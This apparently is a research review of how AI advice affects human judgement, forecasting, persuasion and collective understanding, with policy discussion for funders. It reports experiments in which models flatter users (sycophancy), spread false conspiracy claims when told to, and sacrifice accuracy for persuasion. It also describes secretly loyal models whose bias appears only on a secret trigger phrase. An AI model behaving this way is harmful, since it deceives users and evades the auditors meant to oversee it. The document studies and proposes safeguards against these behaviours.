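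AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Hardly anyone with access to the advice declined. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so they must have abandoned some answers they would have got right alone.

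*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that under-reliance on AI was a bigger problem than over-reliance. It combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched in only 34% of cases when it correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their answer in 80% of cases when it contradicted them and was wrong.

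Judges also often override algorithms. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Overriding isn't always a mistake, since some of the 62 judges in another study outperformed the algorithm.

The worst over-reliance appeared in an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On scans with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

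Timing may explain part of the difference. Berger's participants had already given an answer, which people tend to defend, whereas the radiologists saw each suggestion while still deciding. But the 46 doctors changed their answers far more readily than Berger's participants did, so the task and the AI's apparent expertise probably matter too.

People may also respond to AI advice differently in ordinary work than in experiments. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had AI assessments from those by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't just copying the AI, though it doesn't show how they handled its mistakes.

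### Does a person with AI beat AI alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

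The same team had found this pattern earlier, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reported losses on decision-making tasks and gains on content creation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the results in that review depended most on which partner was stronger. The combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

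Suppose a person who answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly reviews an AI system that answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the person will be wrong in almost four out of five of those disagreements. Overruling the AI will therefore reduce accuracy unless the person is good at recognising the cases where they are right.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

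In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. For example, an official could choose which options to consider and leave the AI to estimate their costs. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so this is more a promising idea to test than an established result. There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

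### AI assistants for forecasters

Since AI now roughly matches the best forecasters on short-term questions, an ordinary user who adjusts its forecasts may well make them worse. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming 2026), a pilot study, suggests that a few people can improve them. Ming put 78 adults in three-person teams, 14 with a language model and 12 without. Each person gave their own probabilities for Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the model.

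| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | — | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | — | 0.035 |

Overall, the AI users averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people without AI and much worse than the models. Those who used AI to check their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% every time. The nine successful collaborators were unusually curious, humble about what they knew and good at seeing other people's perspectives. Among AI users as a whole, intelligence didn't predict accuracy.

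These figures are fragile because Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, two of the groups have only nine members, and teammates' forecasts weren't independent.

The larger, older randomised trial, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), began in November 2023. Its 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean that December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on superforecasters' habits. Another could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that didn't make forecasts.

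People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the deliberately bad assistant made errors 28% smaller, even though the bad assistant's own forecasts were further off on all six questions. Without one unusual question about Bitcoin, the reductions were 41% and 29%. People may have ignored the bad numbers and used the explanations, or the conversation may have made them think harder. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the trial didn't isolate the cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and today's assistants are far more accurate.

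A better forecast may not improve the result its user cares about. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI help made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and tested how accurately it answered when users kept pushing a wrong answer. The model was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to put agreement first.

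The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions and 198 others use one to get feedback on their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the version they used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were.

Of these studies, the one that covered the widest range of tasks found that sycophantic advice can still help. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people some of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together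 than similarly opposed people without a chatbot, and accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

Sycophancy looks more harmful in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

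These results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with franker advice. Sycophantic advice from a knowledgeable model can be better than no advice and still worse than franker advice. When someone asks about a quarrel, the model also has only one side's account and may have few facts to add.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly logical user. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule.

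Suppose 10 possible examples fit a user's guess and 100 fit the true rule. If the chatbot chose a fitting example at random, 8-10-12 would be ten times as likely under the guess as under the true rule, and a user who had been 50% sure of the guess should become 91% sure. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fit the guess, it could have done so under either rule, so the example is not evidence for the guess. Among people with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples, yet the ordinary chatbot's users became more confident.

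Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. But ordinary models already agree with users a lot, and users rate them lower when they are franker. A ministry that chose an AI adviser by asking its staff which one they liked could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

### Losing the habit of thinking

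Short experiments can't show how years of AI advice affect people's judgement. The rule-finding task took a typical participant about five minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their combined results don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

Some early findings are concerning. Berger and colleagues cite research on doctors in Poland who, after getting used to AI help with colonoscopies, found precancerous growths less often without it than they had before. However, the patients examined before and after the doctors got used to AI may have differed. Ming recorded brain activity in seven volunteers and found that a signal some researchers link to mental effort was about 43% weaker in people who mostly adopted the AI's answers than in people working without AI. The sample is far too small to settle anything, and researchers dispute what the signal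 means.

Lost skill would be especially dangerous in an office that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes. Staff would become less able to spot mistakes, while the AI's good record would give them less reason to check. An office could monitor staff skill by having them answer a random tenth of their forecasting questions without AI and tracking those scores over the years.

### Which remedies work

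*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Explanations are the most studied remedy, but they often just make advice more convincing. In the used-car experiment, explanations improved accuracy mainly by getting people to follow a system that was usually right.

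Citations had a similar effect on the 46 doctors. When the model's answer included a supporting citation, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. On those figures, a citation helps overall only if the model corrects a doctor's mistake at least 1.3 times as often as it contradicts a doctor's correct answer. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

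How much it helps to state the AI's confidence depends on the user's expertise and on how uncertain the task is, according to research reviewed by Mishra and colleagues. Requiring people to answer before they see the advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. It may also make them more stubborn, since Berger's participants rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer.

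Ming tried an assistant that asked questions and never gave answers. Thirty percent of people reasoned productively with it, compared with 21% with ordinary models, but they rated it only about 1 or 2 out of 10. People who would otherwise have copied an AI's answers did no better with it than people without AI.

In studies that Mishra and colleagues cite, a dissenting opinion from a second AI adviser made people rely less on the original advice whether or not it was correct, and a unanimous panel made them rely on it too much. Paying people for accuracy partly helped in the "I don't know" experiments.

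In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), general warnings changed what people thought of the model but did not make them less susceptible to it. More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

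The most promising remedy is a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

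In 100 typical cases, the AI would correctly disagree with the first person about 21 times and wrongly disagree about 13 times. People who got ordinary advice fixed about 7 of those 21 mistakes and changed about 3 of the 13 correct answers to wrong ones. Using a tie-breaker fixed about 15 mistakes and made about 7 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 8 correct answers. Always following the AI would also give a net gain of 8, but then no person would have approved the answer.

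The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and Berger and colleagues calculated its results from recorded answers rather than testing it live. It also depends on people having some skill at the task. In some tests on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones, it did worse than AI advice with explanations. If officials do hardly better than chance at predicting whether a rival will honour a treaty, for example, a tie-breaker may add little.

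### From one person to a cabinet

Most of these experiments tested individuals on short tasks, while high-stakes decisions usually involve groups. One exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied quiz teams that could consult AI. The teams used the advice well, missing only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice and switching from a right answer to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Teams that were good at quizzes were not necessarily good at using AI.

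The teams struggled when AI systems appeared to confirm a wrong answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. Agreement also misled the people judging used cars, so it is likely to mislead committees too.

The low error rates are less likely to hold for cabinet ministers. Members of a quiz team share a goal and soon learn the right answer, whereas ministers may disagree about what they want, have careers to protect and never find out whether the rejected option would have been better. But ministers have more time, and staff who can check the AI's claims, which could make them more careful.

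A group can also lose accuracy when its members consult the same AI, even if each of them becomes more accurate. Suppose five committee members are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority decision will be right about 84% of the time. If they all follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 80% because its members now make the same mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research that found this kind of harm, though Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign of it among forecasters. A committee can reduce the risk by having members write down their views before anyone sees the AI's advice.

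Institutions also separate the person who consults an AI from the people who decide. A junior official may ask an AI for advice and put its conclusion in a briefing, which a senior official shortens before the cabinet reads it. By then, the briefing may no longer include the AI's caveats or even mention that an AI was used. Ministers who don't know that advice came from an AI can't discount it for that reason.

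## Whether the tools can be steered toward good use

People often can't tell good AI advice from bad, which makes it easy for whoever runs an AI adviser to mislead them. A donor might fund an honest tool, only for others to adapt it for propaganda or keep the best version for themselves. Supporters of the field accept that this could happen, but they think the design of early tools will affect which uses prevail.

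### Better, worse by accident, or worse on purpose

In a 2026 essay, Forethought described three ways AI could change how well people understand the world, all of which could happen at once.

In the hopeful scenario, the tools work and people use them. Forecasts and background checks become cheap, and anyone who needs it can get knowledge that only a few specialists have now. Honest people gain an advantage because lies are easy to expose. People may also have more time to think if AI does more of their work.

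AI could also make people's understanding worse without anyone intending it. Technology might change the world faster than people can follow, even with the best tools. Plausible but wrong text could pile up in subjects where nobody can easily check it. Frightened people may think less clearly. Some people might get nearly all their information through AI systems that filter out anything unfamiliar.

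Finally, some people will use AI to distort what others believe. They could mass-produce propaganda or slant a popular chatbot. A government that wants to hide a scandal might not need to censor it if AI can bury it under hundreds of readable reports about something else. AI surveillance could make people afraid to look into certain subjects. A company could also distort beliefs without meaning to, by training a model to raise profits without considering how that would slant its answers.

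One reader of the essay added that fake evidence can do harm even if nobody believes it. If people correctly conclude that they can't tell which videos are real, they may stop trying and side with their own group.

### Do early conditions reinforce themselves?

Forethought thinks people could easily end up understanding the world much better or much worse than they ever have, because early conditions tend to reinforce themselves. Finnveden had already argued that bad habits of thought do this. Forethought adds that good reasoning does too, because people who reason well are better at recognising which tools and sources help them, and so improve further. It sees the Scientific Revolution as an example of this. It sees cults as an example of bad reasoning reinforcing itself, since they often cut members off from relatives who ask questions.

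AI adds new ways for mistakes and low standards to persist. Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so they can pick up those models' mistakes. Users who get used to careless answers may stop expecting better ones, which gives companies less reason to improve them.

If a good early tool makes public debate one point more accurate than it would otherwise have been, and that gap is multiplied by r each year, the gap after ten years is r¹⁰ points. That is 6.2 points if r is 1.2, but 0.1 if r is 0.8. Forethought's argument depends on r staying above 1 for quite a long time, and nobody has measured r.

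Some forces push r down. Deceiving a whole society takes effort and willing helpers, and a ruler who distorts the truth more can provoke more opposition. When debate is going well, people stop guarding against what could ruin it. People and institutions also adapt, for example by trusting a new medium less after it has fooled them. Collective reasoning can only improve so far, because some things are too complex to predict, and it can only deteriorate so far, because reality and foreign news make some lies hard to maintain.

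Forethought accepts all this but expects AI to weaken these forces, because a propagandist who has AI needs fewer helpers and society may adapt too slowly. The point about helpers is convincing, but the point about speed is weaker because defenders can use AI too. AI already writes more than half of the corrections that the public sees on X. The historical examples are also inconclusive, since the only propaganda states Forethought lists, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, no longer exist.

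Forethought also suggests that bad conditions may sustain themselves more easily than good ones. Employees could drift into similar information bubbles while their employers and regulators are still working out what to do. If so, preventing harm in the next few years may matter more than reaching the best possible outcome.

### Does the technology favour truth?

Good tools would have an advantage if AI were better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. Early evidence was encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to change their minds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group's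 belief fell 16.8 points more than the control group's in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, the effect was just as large two months later.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when people knew the AI would try to persuade them, thought of the conversation as a debate, or got answers half as long. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could have missed differences of a few points between the other versions. Still, the main reason seems to be that AI can supply relevant evidence about almost any theory.

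Evidence only has to look real to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie, except in the version restricted to accurate claims.

| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
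|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Most of these systems were about as good at spreading the theories as at correcting them, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Adding a sentence or two about accuracy to GPT-4o's instructions cut its effect by roughly two-thirds when it argued for a theory, partly because it then refused or argued the other side in 15% of conversations. The addition made little difference when GPT-4o argued against a theory. This change wasn't a complete fix, because a model can also mislead people by choosing facts that look suspicious and leaving out the context.

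A seventh system, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a developer can build in a preference for truth, but three of the four companies whose newest models the researchers tested had not done so. All four have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Truth had some advantages. Without safeguards, GPT-4o moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. When a second conversation immediately corrected the lies, belief fell below where it had started. People were also more careful about what they would post publicly. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and the rise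 could be chance. However, the posts were only a test, and real victims of propaganda seldom get a correction straight afterwards.

### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

Political persuasion has a similar problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

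Bigger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions made more difference. Of eight instructions tested, telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. It also made the model's claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

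The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer may therefore be able to improve a persuasive model's accuracy without making it less persuasive, though users wouldn't necessarily reward the effort.

AI now also beats expert human persuaders, at least in text. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered them cash prizes. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had received extra coaching, the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, and it lost its advantage. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

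Listeners were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. But AI's persuasive effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This counts against the idea that one early push sets off a lasting spiral, although people who talk to the same assistant every day would get many pushes.

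These experiments give little reason to rely on truth having an advantage, as it did in the older test that Finnveden mentioned. Current AI helps whoever supplies the most convincing-looking evidence, unless its developers make it favour accuracy.

### Trust that is hard to undo

A well-meant tool can do harm if people trust it too soon. Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for cases where early trust in an undeserving tool sustains itself and keeps better tools out. Somebody with a political agenda could cause this deliberately, but Forethought thinks a more likely cause is a mediocre product that arrives first and, for commercial reasons, promotes itself and disparages its rivals.

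Suppose a better claim checker appears, and each year 30% of the old one's remaining users consider switching. If they all switch, 17% of the original users are left after five years. If half of those considering a switch each year first ask the old checker for advice, and its answer persuades them to stay, 44% are left. This delay is serious when AI is changing so quickly, but it isn't permanent. Permanent lock-in would require the tool to control nearly everything its users hear about the alternatives.

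Bad tools keep their influence most easily when users never learn the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science and logic questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had given good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had given only wrong advice. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the bad assistant's record didn't make it less persuasive. Forecasting tools, whose predictions can be checked against outcomes, are therefore less likely to keep undeserved trust than tools that advise on ethics or long-term strategy.

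Forethought's main safeguard is to make tools open to auditors, but few users will read an audit, so someone has to turn the results into a simple public score. That score could partly replace the feedback that Jones's participants needed. Large customers could also help. For example, if a ministry compared its AI adviser with a competing one every year, choosing the wrong one at first would matter much less.

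### Bias toward the builder

Whoever builds an AI adviser makes thousands of small decisions about which sources it relies on and what counts as a good answer. Many of these decisions will favour the builder without anyone planning it, though some people might also do this deliberately. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns about models that are secretly loyal to one person or a small group. If businesses and governments used such a model widely, it could influence millions of decisions in favour of that person or group.

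An evaluator could detect a bias too small for any single user to notice. Suppose an AI adviser should recommend its builder's product in half of a set of evenly matched cases but does so in 52%. Over 100 million such decisions, the bias would steer two million toward that product. An evaluator who tested the adviser on about 4,900 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, and software could run that many tests in an afternoon. Such testing would miss a bias that appears only when someone enters a secret phrase the evaluator doesn't know.

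Longview Philanthropy therefore also wanted to fund ways of protecting models during development, such as auditable records of training data and an independent registry of model fingerprints. Fingerprints can reveal that a model was swapped, but not whether the original was honest. Longview also warns that a government could use such controls to decide what companies may train.

Forethought would like organisations that serve the public to build the tools, because they have less reason to slant them for profit or votes. But a nonprofit may still slant its tools toward its donors' opinions, including those of longtermist donors, and it may lack the computing power to compete. For a group with a small budget, testing other people's tools, as Forethought suggests, looks more useful than building an adviser that might attract few users.

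### Better advice for people who already have power

An honest and accurate AI adviser can still do harm if only the strongest side has it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could buy the best systems, or everyone could have the same system and the company behind it could gain power by deciding which positions the system will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

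Money may not be decisive in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Money matters more for strategic advice, because a government that can afford to examine a thousand plans has an advantage over an opposition that can afford only ten.

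Longview Philanthropy adds that leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI does those jobs, good advice becomes more dangerous when a leader has bad aims, because fewer people have to agree to the plan.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* recommends making the tools widely available and helping important institutions use them, so that no group gets too far ahead. One way to do this would be to give rivals, such as a government and its opposition, access at the same time. That could also help the public. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two AI systems. Among people who consulted a single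 AI system that argued for one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but hearing both sides clearly helped people more than hearing one. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates instead of people, so an opposition party shouldn't rely on a cheap chatbot to judge them.

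Equal formal access can also hide large differences in what parties can do with the adviser. An opposition needs staff who know how to use it and enough computing power to run it properly. Simultaneous access is still worth having between political parties, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of an AI company that keeps its strongest model for itself.

Donors can pay for some of the missing staff and computing power. Longview Philanthropy took applications until 2 July 2026 for grants that were typically $100,000 to $2 million. One of its twelve priority areas was AI tools for citizens, which it suggested could give every journalist, judge and legislative assistant something like an expert research team. The grants are a new source of money for tools that Coefficient Giving might once have funded, although applicants had to show how their work would reduce extreme concentrations of power.

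### Release to everyone

Fraudsters and propagandists can also use a tool that is available to everyone. 80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or failures to cooperate. It concludes that helping people understand the world should prevent more harm than it causes, though it admits that this won't hold for every tool.

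The reply is convincing for tools that no single user can do much damage with. A fraudster, for example, gains little from a program that traces quotations to their source. Forethought thinks such programs naturally favour defenders, because a trail of sources is hard to fake. The reply is less convincing for tools that persuade people or help conspirators find each other, since one successful misuse could outweigh thousands of harmless uses.

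One safeguard on Finnveden's list is a possible law requiring a political campaign's chatbot to take the same position with every voter. It would stop a candidate from promising lower taxes to one person and higher spending to another, and auditors could check compliance by posing as different voters. It should still allow a chatbot to explain a policy more simply to a teenager. But the law would do little to make AI less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in the 2025 study that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their effect on average.

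Requiring AI to disclose that it is trying to persuade people wouldn't protect them much either, since the warning made little difference in the conspiracy experiments. A rule requiring accuracy looks more promising, because a simple instruction to GPT-4o to be accurate worked fairly well, although a model can still mislead people with true statements. Such rules would bind political parties and large companies, but not a foreign propagandist running a small model on a private computer.

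That propagandist must also get people to listen. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation, average opinion across all voters would shift by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. The owner of a chatbot that people use every day already has an audience. Misuse by the owners of popular assistants may therefore be a greater danger than misuse by outsiders, and is also easier to regulate.

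### How much can a funder influence?

Sceptics doubt that donors can steer how these tools are used. A funder cannot control who adopts a tool or what they use it for. Other developers can copy the code and remove the safeguards, and a well-intentioned start-up may be sold to a company that does not share its intentions. Even 80,000 Hours, which is broadly enthusiastic, expects some projects to achieve very little and others to do harm. It would like perhaps a few hundred careful people to enter the field for now, far fewer than Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposals would require.

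Supporters answer that somebody will get the advantage of being first whatever they do. For this reason, Forethought thinks that building a tool earlier doesn't clearly make bad trust lock-in more likely. If everyone who worries about lock-in declines to build these tools, the advantage will go to people who aren't worried about it.

This is a good answer only if the funded tool has a real chance of becoming the leading tool or of changing the one that leads. For example, if a careful tool would do $1 billion more good than a careless one, and a grant raises its chance of becoming the standard from 10% to 12%, the grant is worth $20 million. A grant that instead persuades people to rely on AI advice before any careful tool is ready could do more harm than good.

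The answer also depends on what the tool is for. Supporters have the better case on chatbots that give facts and advice, because hundreds of millions of people already use them and a donor who avoids the area won't stop that. It isn't certain that anyone will build a confidential service for recruiting political allies, though, and the first version might show others how. In that case the sceptics are right that good intentions offer little protection, and a delay could be valuable.

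Funders have some control because they can pay in stages, require independent tests before each payment, and choose which institutions get help with adoption. Longview Philanthropy asked applicants to explain how their projects could backfire and how others might misuse the results.

A funder can also improve the assistants people already use, without finding users for a new one. It could pay researchers to repeat Costello and colleagues' experiment on every major model and publish how readily each spreads false claims when told to. A company whose model did badly could start with the accuracy instruction that worked on GPT-4o.
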